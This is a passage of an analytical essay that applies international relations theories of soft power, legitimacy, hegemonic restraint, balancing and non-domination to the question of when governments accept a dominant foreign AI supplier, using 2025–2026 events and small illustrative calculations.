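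Rose's main result, that countries that like each other trade more, did not hold in a test that compared each pair of countries with itself over time. The estimate for net opinion fell from 0.80 in the main model to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Rose wrote that this made him nervous about strong claims. The main result could also be due to old ties that his model missed. Eight years may be too short to detect changes within a pair, but the failure matters for AI suppliers because the attraction view implies that customers will leave when a supplier's reputation sours. Rose's later paper, *Agent Orange, Trump, Soft Power, and Exports*, used Gallup polls from up to 157 countries between 2006 and 2017 and found that a one per cent rise in approval of a country's leadership raised its exports by around 0.66%.

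### What could make an AI supplier attractive

An AI developer can reach foreign publics more directly than most governments can. Within a week of R1's release in January 2025, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's technology. Millions of people can try such an assistant without their government's approval.

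A useful assistant is a source of soft power, in Nye's sense, only if good experiences with it improve people's view of the supplier, or if they come to share the supplier's idea of how such a system should behave. On its own, a free service is closer to an inducement, and Hurd would attribute its use to self-interest. An American who downloaded DeepSeek's app for help with homework did not thereby come to want what Beijing wants.

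Openly published research is a better fit, because it resembles the academic exchanges that Nye admired. Between 1958 and 1988 about 50,000 Soviet citizens visited the United States on formal exchanges. American sceptics feared that they would steal secrets, but the visitors also took home political ideas. One of them, Aleksandr Yakovlev, studied at Columbia University in 1958 and later became a liberalising influence on Mikhail Gorbachev. Engineers abroad who learn from a developer's papers may pick up its methods and perhaps some of its outlook. As with Yakovlev, the benefits could take decades to arrive.

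Open-weight release deals with the credibility problem differently, because a hospital that runs the model itself does not have to trust the developer's promises about patient data. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) points out that the hospital would still have to evaluate risks from the weights and the training.

An attractive model may not make its developer's country attractive. If culture is a source of soft power, the Chinese company DeepSeek may have been spreading some of America's. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with data on national cultures and found that DeepSeek-V3's answers were closer to American than to Chinese values under all six ways of prompting it.

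Censorship makes a model less attractive. *Echoes of Power* (2025) separates explicit bias, such as DeepSeek's refusals to answer some political questions, from soft bias in what an answer emphasises and how it frames a topic, and it describes soft bias as potentially more serious because users may not notice it. A refusal damages the supplier's credibility at once, while slanted framing does no damage until somebody exposes it, and then it casts doubt on every earlier answer, much as the claims about Iraqi weapons did. Partisan control would have the same effect. If foreign doctors suspected that the party in power in Washington could change a model's answers about vaccines or abortion, they would have reason to doubt its advice on other subjects too.

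### Whether the United States has given up its soft power

In *The End of America's Soft Power*, Stephen Walt (2026) argues that the United States has abandoned soft power, one of its main international strengths. Walt is a realist, a scholar who thinks power largely drives international politics, and he grants that soft power is hard to acquire without hard power. But he thinks a country can have plenty of hard power and almost no soft power, as Putin's Russia does. The second Trump administration has used tariff threats to force one-sided trade deals, used military force in more than six countries and made little effort to justify any of this. It has also dismantled its aid agency, tried to close the broadcaster Voice of America and left dozens of international organisations. Walt expects other countries to become less willing to cooperate with a power they see as erratic and vindictive.

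Polls support part of his argument. *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability. What Happened?* (Huang, 2026) describes a July 2026 Pew survey in which most of the 36 countries surveyed viewed China more favourably than the United States. In Sweden, the share who considered the United States a reliable partner fell from 83% in 2022 to 31%.

Blaze Media's *Why American culture still rules the world* (2026), an opinion piece, replies to Walt that teenagers everywhere still watch American shows and want American phones, whatever Washington does. Drezner (2026), in *American Soft Power Still Has Some Juice*, is far more critical of the administration but also notes that ordinary Americans charmed foreign visitors during the 2026 World Cup. He doubts this will make much difference to world politics in the short term. Culture is an even weaker defence for AI suppliers, because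 patients whose records pass through an American system have to trust many people, which viewers of an American series don't have to do.

A better reply to Walt is that these declines have reversed before. Asia Times reports that US favourability jumped from 34% to 62% when Joe Biden took office, and Huang thinks the present deficit may be cyclical too. Yerkes is less hopeful because this administration is destroying the agencies and programmes that earlier recoveries relied on. Even if opinion recovers, frequent swings are a problem for a ministry that has to plan years ahead. When a yearly survey asked Southeast Asians to choose between the two powers, they narrowly preferred China in 2024, the United States in 2025 and China again in 2026.

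Slaughter questions how much of the decline in opinion is a loss of soft power, since tariffs and threats to take allies' territory are hard power. She also reports that the fall is steep in Europe but much smaller in countries such as India, Brazil and South Africa, perhaps because their publics never thought America lived up to its values. But the administration's stated aims include dominance in AI and in the standards that shape it, and standards are of little use unless other countries adopt them.

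If acceptance has to be attracted, it should follow how people regard the supplier's country and conduct. Of two countries that face the same prices and alternatives, the one friendlier to the United States should use more American AI. A scandal or a censored answer should reduce acceptance even while the product improves, particularly for uses the public hears about, such as national patient records. Existing contracts would delay the effect. CEIAS's *Poll* predicts that lost trust may do little to American influence at first but will lead countries that can afford it to prepare alternatives. Sweden is a good place to check. If this view is right, American companies should now find it harder than in 2022 to sell their models to Swedish public bodies, even though the models are far better.

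## The view that the leader must share control

Some scholars of international relations think weaker states willingly follow a powerful one when it limits its own freedom to act and lets them take part in its decisions. On this view, a better reputation would not be enough to make an American supplier's dominance acceptable, because it would not give Swedish officials any say in what the supplier does next.

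Proponents of this view start by distinguishing resources from influence. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, reported that in 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. They thought such figures did not settle whether the order around the strongest state was coercive or legitimate. A capability lead in AI is a resource in the same sense.

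### Giving up some advantage to keep the rest

Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) is about what the winners of major wars did with their sudden advantage in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. A victor can dominate the weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept. Ikenberry thought an accepted order required a bargain. Weaker states fear that the victor will dominate or abandon them. The victor knows that its advantage will shrink and that forcing others to comply year after year is expensive. It therefore joins institutions that limit what it can do and gives weaker states regular opportunities to influence it. In return, they accept its leadership and many of the rules it prefers, which may outlast its advantage.

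After 1945 the United States bound itself to Western Europe and Japan through alliances and multilateral economic bodies, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. American democracy helped because allied governments could see decisions coming, lobby against them and notice early if Washington was going back on its word. A private AI developer is much less open. A health ministry that uses its models may learn of a new usage rule only when the developer announces it.

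The bargain can be put as a sum, again with invented numbers. Suppose a leading supplier earns 100 a year while it can dictate terms, but only 20 a year once rivals have caught up, because customers who resented its terms then leave. If it shares control it earns 80 a year, but its customers stay. Restraint costs it 20 a year during the lead and brings in 60 a year afterwards. Over twenty years, with a lead that lasts L years, restraint pays if

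20L < 60 × (20 − L),

which means that L is less than 15. The size of the lead is a separate matter, since a developer that is only a few months ahead may stay a few months ahead for years. A supplier that cares more about next year's revenue than about the following decade will also be less willing to bind itself, and one that expects its lead to be permanent has no reason of this kind to do so.

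Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, distinguishes three kinds of hegemonic order. In the first, weaker states would overturn the order if they could. In the second, they tolerate the risk of being dominated or abandoned because the leader provides useful services, such as military protection or access to its market. In the third and most developed kind, institutions restrain the leader so much that the hierarchy is hard to see. The hospital that keeps a foreign AI system because nothing else is as good is in the second kind of order, and sharing control is supposed to move it to the third.

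### Officials who come to agree, and a contract for order

In *Socialization and Hegemonic Power* (1990), Ikenberry and Charles Kupchan argued that a dominant state can win other countries' consent by changing what their leaders believe as well as what those leaders stand to gain. It may persuade them directly, offer inducements that they later justify to themselves, or rebuild their institutions from inside, as the United States did in occupied Germany and Japan. The public may adopt the dominant state's norms first, but these have little effect on policy until the governing elite shares them.

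On this account, a supplier should pay most attention to the senior doctors and officials who would set a country's rules for medical AI. If they sat on the committee that designed the safety tests, they might come to see those tests as the right ones. But Ikenberry and Kupchan also found that such changes of belief mostly happen after wars, crises and the use of coercive power, which weakens any claim that consent is an alternative to force.

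David Lake, in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), described dominance as a kind of contract. The dominant state provides order, including protection and enforceable rules, and subordinate states comply and come to regard its commands as rightful. To keep that authority, the leader has to provide order even when that requires sacrifice, and show that it will not abuse its position. Lake found that countries more closely tied to American authority spent less on defence and were more likely to join American-led wars. Self-interest could explain both, since a protected country has less need for its own military. He thought the exchange itself created an obligation, which is closer to Beetham's view of consent than to Hurd's.

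In Lake's terms, the ministry follows the supplier's usage rules and in return receives updates, security fixes and a service that works in an emergency. If the supplier withdraws the system from a customer that has kept the rules, it breaks this bargain, even if the written terms allow the withdrawal.

### Why a leader cannot grant itself legitimacy

Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, described three social mechanisms that limit sole great powers and help explain why they often fail to get their way. One is legitimation. A leader needs others to regard its power as rightful, and because only they can grant that legitimacy, seeking it gives them some of the leader's power.

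Institutionalisation also limits a leader's power. Leaders commonly make their power legitimate by building it into laws and organisations, which then develop rules and purposes of their own that the leader finds hard to control. An AI supplier that set up an independent safety board, for example, could not count on the board to approve its next model. In Ikenberry's account the leader chooses how much freedom to give up, whereas in Finnemore's it may lose more than it intended.

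The last is hypocrisy. A leader that justifies its power by principles will sometimes break them, and if it does so blatantly it loses legitimacy. Yet some hypocrisy is useful, because it lets a leader keep its principles in general while making exceptions that serve its interests. *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell and Finnemore, 2013) argues that the leakers Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden did damage less by revealing new facts than by documenting what Washington was doing, so that allies could no longer pretend not to know. A ministry might likewise suspect for years that its supplier keeps patients' data, then be forced to act within a week of seeing a leaked memo.

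### A standard for a supplier with fifty customers

These theories explain when others will *believe* that power is legitimate. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposed a standard for when international bodies such as the World Trade Organization actually have a right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane wanted it to be less demanding than justice, because people disagree too much about justice for institutions to win support if they had to be fully just. They wrote for institutions that states create, although Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public.

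If an American company's closed model were used in the health services of fifty countries, thirty-five of them democracies, the company would decide what the model refuses to answer, and the US government could order it to suspend the service.

**Consent.** Buchanan and Keohane presume an institution illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. They do not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. The company would therefore need the continuing agreement of most of the thirty-five democracies, perhaps through contracts that come up for renewal every few years. Even that would not be enough, because a weak state's consent is hardly voluntary when staying out would do it serious harm. If thirty of the fifty countries have no comparable system to turn to, their signatures are weak evidence that they consent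 freely.

**Minimal moral acceptability.** An institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, liberty and subsistence. The company would fail this test if it kept passing patients' records to a police force that used them to find and detain dissidents, but not merely because it refused to serve a fifty-first country for free. To say that refusal was a failure would be what Buchanan and Keohane call "duty dumping", which means giving an institution a duty only because it has the money and nobody else is acting.

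**Comparative benefit** requires the institution to provide benefits that people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and people could move to it without excessive transition costs. A company with a large capability lead easily meets this requirement. But the condition about transition costs has an odd result when applied to a supplier, because the harder the company makes it to leave, the less a better rival counts against its legitimacy.

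**Integrity.** An institution undermines its claim to rule when its actions repeatedly and grossly contradict what it professes, though a single lapse is not enough. Buchanan and Keohane's examples include the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. The company would be doing much the same if it enforced its usage rules against small customers but overlooked identical conduct by customers the US government favored.

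**Accountability** requires standards, information about whether the institution meets them, and people who can penalize it when it doesn't. The usual problem is that an institution answers to the wrong people. The World Bank, for instance, was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. The company already answers to its shareholders and the American government. To answer to its customers as well, it would have to give the fifty ministries something like audit rights and contractual penalties. Outsiders, including patients' groups, should also be able to dispute whom the company must answer to.

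**Transparency.** Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their more consequential decisions in public and to allow timely criticism, perhaps by publishing proposed rules and inviting comments. An AI company might, for example, publish a planned change to what its model says about vaccines and answer objections before making it. Outsiders may find it very hard to judge whether the model is safe, but they can easily tell if the company ignores requests for information. Persistent refusal creates a presumption that an institution is illegitimate. An AI company has a better excuse for secrecy than a trade body, because some test results could help people misuse its model. It would therefore probably need inspectors who can see the results it withholds from the public.

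The three criteria of moral acceptability, benefit and integrity are matters of degree, and an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it satisfies more of them. Buchanan and Keohane allow exceptions where the alternative is grim and the institution is willing to correct its faults. A company whose system saved lives that nothing else could save might therefore count as legitimate despite serious defects, so a capability lead gives it some legitimacy even on this standard.

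### Proposals to share control of AI

On 17 June 2026, five days after the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, AI executives joined heads of government for a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an American-led coalition. Amodei reportedly wanted its members to cooperate on structured access to leading models (access for approved users under agreed conditions) and on a chip trade that excluded China. Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed that he told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" and that Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" working closely with other democracies.

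Amodei had given his reasons earlier that month in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, so that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing modern marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent. He therefore wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members, denies them to adversaries, coordinates safety rules, provides mutual defense and spreads AI's benefits to poorer countries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, making joining steadily more attractive than staying out.

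This is only partly a proposal to share control. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but Amodei describes no way for the others to overrule Washington or a developer. The benefits for members resemble Lake's contract, and the growing disadvantage of staying out is closer to hard power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar offer two weeks later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a forum of government representatives and independent experts that would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

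The other governments mostly wanted a guarantee of access. French president Emmanuel Macron pushed for a scheme of "trusted partners" and, according to the Indian Express, warned that nobody would pay for American models if they feared a shutdown at any moment. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that an OpenAI executive told reporters shared standards might become a route to continued access. That might matter to a ministry that now puts the yearly risk of a cut-off above its threshold. If a suspension needed the agreement of a council that included its government, the ministry could expect fewer cut-offs without having to trust Washington's assurances. Its doctors and patients might also resent the supplier less, which would raise the threshold.

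Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urges governments to accept the companies' idea if civil society and governments help write the standards and compliance is compulsory. Its model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering and whose blacklist can damage a country's standing in financial markets. Strategic restraint needs rules that discipline the leader, whereas the blacklist disciplines countries that fall short. Brookings also suggests audits of company conduct, which would come closer to disciplining the leader.

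Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to the membership of the coalition Amodei proposes. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside the coalition alike, and Ryan thinks rules are legitimate only if those expected to obey them helped to write them. Developing countries appear in Amodei's plan once, as recipients of benefits. Ryan would begin with a process in the UN General Assembly and give the most exposed states a central part in setting the tests. A defender of the coalition could answer that a small group can agree sooner and admit others later, but the later members would then join under rules that others wrote. Clark (2001), in *Another ‘double movement’*, described how principles of this kind worked after 1945. Commitments to multilateralism, collective security and liberal rights kept communist states out of the inner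 circle during the Cold War and became its conditions of entry afterwards. Clark thought they also preserved advantages that Western states already had.

By November 2026 part of a coalition existed. The United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The partners included Japan, India and Britain, as well as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. No member of the European Union signed. The signatories agreed to work together against theft and smuggling of AI technology, and China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings. VOA's account mentions nothing that gives the partners a say over American models.

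An allied project would share more control, because the allies would build the system together. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies gradually merge their largest training efforts into one public-private partnership. He thinks it would be more legitimate, safer, less threatening to rivals and less open to misuse than a project run by a single company or state. He also expects frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest firms and governments. The partnership would start with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

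Belfield also proposes an international agency to check each country's AI regulation, and an agreement that only countries passing the check could import advanced chips. Access to chips would be the reward for joining. He thinks enforcement is more feasible than for nuclear material because a few companies control many steps in making chips. He assumes that AI progress will continue to depend mainly on computing power, and grants that big improvements in algorithms would weaken his case. An American-led partnership could also repeat the World Bank's problem of answering mainly to its largest contributor.

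Full international ownership would go furthest. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would jointly support it, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on such development by anyone else. They did not claim to show that governments would agree to this. The country in the lead would have to give up the most. A looser model is INTELSAT, the satellite organisation that the United States founded with other countries in 1964 and at first dominated.

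### Whether institutions can hold the strong

Realists doubt that any of these bodies would restrain a leader that wanted to act alone. In their view, institutions reflect the distribution of power, and a strong state obeys them only while it is convenient. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised *After Victory* but doubted its central idea that institutions such as NATO can bind a great power.

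Events in 2026 support the realist view. After the Trump administration lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Washington also asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but had reversed that request by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had a testing institute, a close alliance with the United States and an established practice of early access, yet American officials could still interrupt the arrangement with a request. The reversal suggests that the practice was somewhat durable, but Washington made that decision too.

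Ikenberry accepts that American power is the core of the order, but he argues that power alone cannot explain what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed. If institutions only reflected the distribution of power and a common threat, America's allies should have drifted away in the 1990s. Instead Germany and Japan kept their alliances, NATO reaffirmed its ties, and no great power organised a coalition against the United States. He thinks institutional limits made American power less frightening and so made resistance less worthwhile. Institutions are also hard to leave once governments and companies have planned around them. Roland (2003), reviewing *After Victory*, summed up the American formula as "more and stickier institutions".

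The lack of resistance to American power in the 1990s is weaker evidence for this view than it looks, because other states may have accepted that power or been unable to resist it. Ikenberry himself notes that weaker states also fail to resist a leader when they cannot, and some realists think American power was so great that no coalition against it could have succeeded. On the other side, the realist Kenneth Waltz expected a balance of power to return but could not say when, so his prediction is hard to refute.

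Restraint may pay even if realists are mostly right. In the earlier sum, suppose there is only a probability q that the shared arrangements survive once the lead has gone, and that otherwise the supplier ends up with 20 a year as before. Restraint then pays if

20L < 60q × (20 − L).

If the institutions have a one in two chance of succeeding (q = 0.5), binding itself to them benefits the leader for any lead shorter than 12 years. If q is one in ten, the limit falls to about four and a half years. A leader that expects a brief advantage should therefore bind itself even to institutions it thinks will probably fail. Its followers have to judge whether they can rely on its promises while the lead lasts.

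If this view is right, countries should accept the leader's AI more readily when the leader limits its own power and gives them a say in decisions. Governments choosing between two suppliers that are equally capable, cheap and well liked should prefer the one whose decisions they can contest. A suspension that partner governments had voted for should damage acceptance less than an equally long one that Washington ordered alone. Countries with a say should move towards formal authorisation and endorsement, while those without one should remain reluctant users and look for alternatives. Britain's government tests models before release and signed the November declaration, so a British ministry should be readier to build on American AI than a Swedish one.

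## The view that dominance itself provokes resistance

Some scholars think that great power makes others uneasy however considerately its holder behaves. If they are right, other countries would want an alternative to a dominant developer's models even if the developer had a good reputation and gave them a seat on a committee. A British ministry, for example, might want one even though its government gets early access to American models.

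Two separate arguments support this view. One is that a supplier that behaves well now may behave badly later, when it is too late to build an alternative. The other is that depending on someone who could harm you at will is wrong in itself, even if the harm never comes. Years of good behaviour might ease the fear behind the first argument, but they are irrelevant to the second.

### Fear of power and fear of threat

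Waltz argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that states look after their own survival because no world government protects them from stronger states, and that a great concentration of power anywhere alarms them. They respond by building up their own strength (internal balancing) or joining with others (external balancing). Waltz's examples include the reactions to Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler.

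Waltz expected a world with a single great power to be short-lived, partly because such a power takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. But even if it behaves with "moderation, restraint, and forbearance", weaker states will worry about what it does next. During the Cold War, America's allies could rely on its protection because protecting them served American interests against the Soviet Union. Once the Soviet Union was gone, Waltz thought, Washington could act abroad as it pleased. A developer with no close competitor is in a similar position. It may mean well, but no rival's offer forces it to keep the same prices or usage rules next year.

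Stephen Walt thought Waltz's theory left out too much. After studying the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, he concluded that states balance against the state that seems most threatening, which may not be the strongest. In his balance-of-threat theory, how threatening a state seems depends on its overall power, its offensive capability, how near it is and what others believe it intends.

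A developer's capability lead corresponds to overall power. Geographic distance means little for software, so the nearest equivalent is probably how far the system reaches into a country's hospitals, courts and power stations. Offensive capability is what the supplier or its government could do with that reach, from reading records to stopping the service in a crisis. Intentions correspond to what officials believe about the people in control. A supplier can improve that belief by behaving well, but this doesn't reduce its power or its reach.

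Walt's emphasis on nearness suggests that Belgium, for example, might find a dominant French developer harder to accept than an American one. Similarly, Waltz quotes a European diplomat who said that Europeans could agree on American leadership but not on leadership by one of their own.

### Resistance by other means

No military coalition formed against the United States after 1991. Some scholars concluded that states were resisting in a quieter way that the scholars called soft balancing. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, described it as using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay, frustrate and undermine American plans without challenging American military strength. He warned that it could lead to ordinary balancing if the Bush administration kept acting alone.

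The political scientist T. V. Paul expects soft balancing when the dominant state worries others without endangering their sovereignty, provides benefits they cannot replace, and cannot easily retaliate because the resistance is indirect. In 1999, for example, Russia and China feared that NATO's intervention in Kosovo would set a precedent for their own breakaway regions. They prevented the United Nations from approving it, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia anyway. UN members also withheld approval for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The invasion went ahead, but Paul thinks the lack of approval led many potential allies to keep their troops at home.

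Paul's conditions could easily describe the customers of a closed AI model. They might resist its developer through competition cases, procurement rules or votes in standards bodies. Paul wrote about diplomacy, mostly at the United Nations, but France's SecNumCloud label could work in a similarly indirect way. It shuts out American cloud providers without naming any, so the United States would find it awkward to retaliate.

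But France may simply have wanted to protect medical records. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, object that scholars kept labelling ordinary disagreements as balancing. The label is correct only if a government is acting against the concentration of power itself, and would not have acted if the United States had been weaker. They compared soft balancing with four other explanations: economic interest, regional security concerns, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. In the best-known cases, including Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme and opposition to the Iraq War, they found no evidence that American power was the reason. Goldsmith and Horiuchi's finding that governments with hostile publics were less likely to send troops to Iraq fits the domestic politics explanation.

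Allies also obstructed Washington during the Cold War. France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the international monetary system, yet it was not seen as a Soviet ally. Obstruction by an ally is therefore not enough to show resistance to dominance, and the French health platform is poor evidence of it. The data protection objection would apply to a small American host as much as to Microsoft, and a French company won the contract.

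### Whether a lead can be too large to resist

Brooks and Wohlforth's *World Out of Balance* goes further and argues that a sufficiently large lead ends balancing. States do try to stop a country from becoming dominant, but once its dominance is well established, matching it costs too much, and the further ahead it gets, the less likely they are to try. The American share of military spending by the major powers rose from 47% in 1991 to 66% in 2006, whereas it would be expected to fall if the others had been balancing.

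Paul explains the same calm differently. He thinks the other major powers had the means to build a counterweight, since China and Russia together needed only a rough balance. But they did not fear for their existence, because some had nuclear weapons, the United States had not given material support to separatists in China, India or Russia, and the Vietnam War had shown how hard it was to occupy a country whose people resisted.

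These explanations have opposite implications for a developer that pulls far ahead. If other states did not resist because of the cost, a larger AI lead would make the leader safer. If they did not resist because they felt secure, a larger lead would endanger the leader once it seemed to threaten their independence.

A small calculation shows how both fear and cost could matter. Suppose a group of countries values independence from a foreign supplier at 10 a year for every month of the supplier's lead, because a larger lead gives them more to fear. Closing a lead of L months costs them L² a year, because each further month requires more chips and scarcer researchers. The net benefit of balancing is then

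10L − L².

The incentive to resist is 16 for a lead of two months, peaks at 25 at five months, falls back to 16 at eight months and is negative beyond ten. These figures are made up, but resistance will follow this pattern whenever the cost of catching up eventually grows faster than the fear. Waltz could therefore be right about moderate leads and Brooks and Wohlforth about very large ones. Countries that give up at eleven months would still be reluctant users who had not accepted the supplier, and they would try again if catching up became cheaper.

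Scholars still disagree about American power. Korolev argues that Russia's foreign policy under Putin is traditional hard balancing. He groups the theories of why no country balanced against the United States into six conditions and finds that only one still holds. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, accept that the United States has become less dominant over twenty years but still place it safely at the top. In a reply posted by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Joshua Shifrinson agrees that the United States is the strongest country but argues that it is no longer the only great power.

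The best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best American ones, so the United States is not far enough ahead to make China give up. Most other countries could not afford to build a leading model even if the gap were small.

### The objection of principle

The philosopher Philip Pettit's objection to dominance does not depend on predicting anyone's behaviour. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination rather than as non-interference. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to consider the interests of those it affects.

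Suppose an AI supplier has served a health ministry for ten years without reading a patient's record, raising a price unfairly or interrupting the service. On Pettit's account, it still dominates the ministry if it could do those things tomorrow without having to answer for them. Refusing to sell may also count as interference, since Pettit's examples include a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine. In later work he extended his account of domination to relations between peoples, and included private bodies such as corporations among those that can dominate a state.

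A benevolent supplier therefore cannot remove the objection by being more benevolent. It would have to make its power accountable, for example by signing contracts that a neutral court enforces or by giving customers a vote on suspensions. Ikenberry recommends similar arrangements because they make a leader's position last. On Pettit's view, customers are owed these arrangements even if they are content.

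Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that unused power reduces freedom only in proportion to the likelihood that someone will use it. On their view, if the chance of a cut-off is one in ten thousand, the ministry has lost almost no freedom. Pettit answers that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master, since flattery lowers the risk of interference. Likewise, a minister who praised an American president to keep a service running would gain freedom, which is hard to believe.

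A better reply is that the ministry, unlike a slave, signed a contract, can go back to a weaker system, and may have several suppliers to choose from. Pettit accepts that people in a market need not be dominated if they can take their business elsewhere. Many patients would also prefer an accurate diagnosis to an independent ministry. I think this reply succeeds when the developer's lead is small. As the lead grows, leaving becomes harder and the ministry has fewer real alternatives, so the reply is weakest where the objection matters most. Even then, Pettit has shown only that people would have good reason to object. Surveys and case studies are needed to find out whether they do.

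### Sovereign AI and hedging

Governments that fear dependence or object to it on principle can try to build sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. A government can invest in data, computing power, models, and the languages and values that a system reflects, but each additional investment yields less than the one before. Control over models depends partly on the product of data and computing power, so plentiful data is of little help to a country with few chips.

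The government must also choose how open to be to foreign technology, on a scale O from 0 (self-sufficiency) to 1 (fully networked). Openness brings benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which grow more and more slowly, and exposure to risk of pO. With α as the weight on sovereignty and λ as the government's sensitivity to risk, the best choice, as long as it falls between 0 and 1, is

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k.

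For example, let α = 0.5, g = 2, k = 4 and λp = 1. The best level of openness is then 0.75. It falls to 0.25 if the government becomes twice as sensitive to risk, and reaches zero only if its sensitivity quadruples. Most governments should end up somewhere in between. A larger foreign lead may not change the best level much, because it makes openness both more useful (a higher g) and riskier (a higher p). If g and p both double, the best level stays the same.

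This is one reason many buyers settle for hedging, which means using a foreign supplier while preparing an alternative. Another is that complete control is hard to keep. A model that a country trained itself may come to depend on outside services as it is updated, and almost every country buys its advanced chips from abroad. Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, find that India's IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.14 billion, has given the country a foothold in data, computing power and norms but less control over models. The United Arab Emirates is pursuing a sovereign cloud with Microsoft.

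Hedging also gives a buyer bargaining power. In the earlier calculation, a foreign system was worth 100 a year to the ministry and the alternative 60. If we ignore the risk of a cut-off, the supplier could raise its price by up to 40 before the ministry left. With a Chinese model worth 85 available, it could raise the price by only 15. The Chinese model could therefore save the ministry 25 a year even if the ministry never used it.

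Countries with some technical strength can bargain in several ways. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states". They delay commitments to keep access to both American and Chinese technology, align with one power on selected matters, and broker agreement between rival sets of rules. Tran thinks brokering is possible because nobody can fully explain why a large model gives the answers it does, so governments have to rely on audits and certificates. Neither Washington nor Beijing can readily verify the other's claims, but a country that both trusted could do the certifying. Its influence would shrink if one side's models became so much better that buyers no longer cared about the other's.

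Major powers may do more than hedge. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one state lasting dominance, by corrupting its training, hacking its data centres or, if that fails, attacking them physically.

### Predatory hegemony

*The Predatory Hegemon* (Walt 2026) examines what happens when a dominant state stops trying to reassure others. Walt defines a predatory hegemon as a dominant great power that tries to get the larger share of every deal, from allies as much as from rivals. It would rather have a bargain that leaves its partner worse off than one in which both gain but the partner gains more. It also demands displays of deference to discourage others from resisting. A benign hegemon, by contrast, thinks its own security and wealth increase when its partners prosper.

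Walt thinks the second Trump administration fits this description. In July 2025 it imposed a 40% tariff on Brazil in a failed attempt to get former president Jair Bolsonaro pardoned. It then raised tariffs on India to 50%, and shortly afterwards Narendra Modi went to China for a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Walt also notes that influential figures in the Emirates and elsewhere bought billions of dollars of tokens from the Trump family's cryptocurrency business around the time the Emirates obtained special access to restricted chips.

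Many governments gave in at first because new supply chains are expensive and take years to set up. Walt expects them to use those years to become less dependent. Canada, for instance, aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. Threats also lose their force over time. If Washington keeps threatening to withdraw military protection and never does, people stop believing it, and if it does withdraw, it can no longer use the threat. A supplier that threatened to cut off access to AI would have the same problem, though it could restore access more quickly than a government could restore an alliance.

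Walt expects the United States to become poorer, less secure and less influential as other countries quietly make different arrangements, though he thinks it is too strong and too well placed to face a vast coalition. His account gives little support to the idea that dominance provokes resistance whatever the leader does. He says American power was most successful when leaders used it with restraint, and that countries now have somewhere else to turn because China is an economic and military peer. The leader's conduct and the alternatives open to others both seem to matter, which fits balance of threat better than Waltz's theory.

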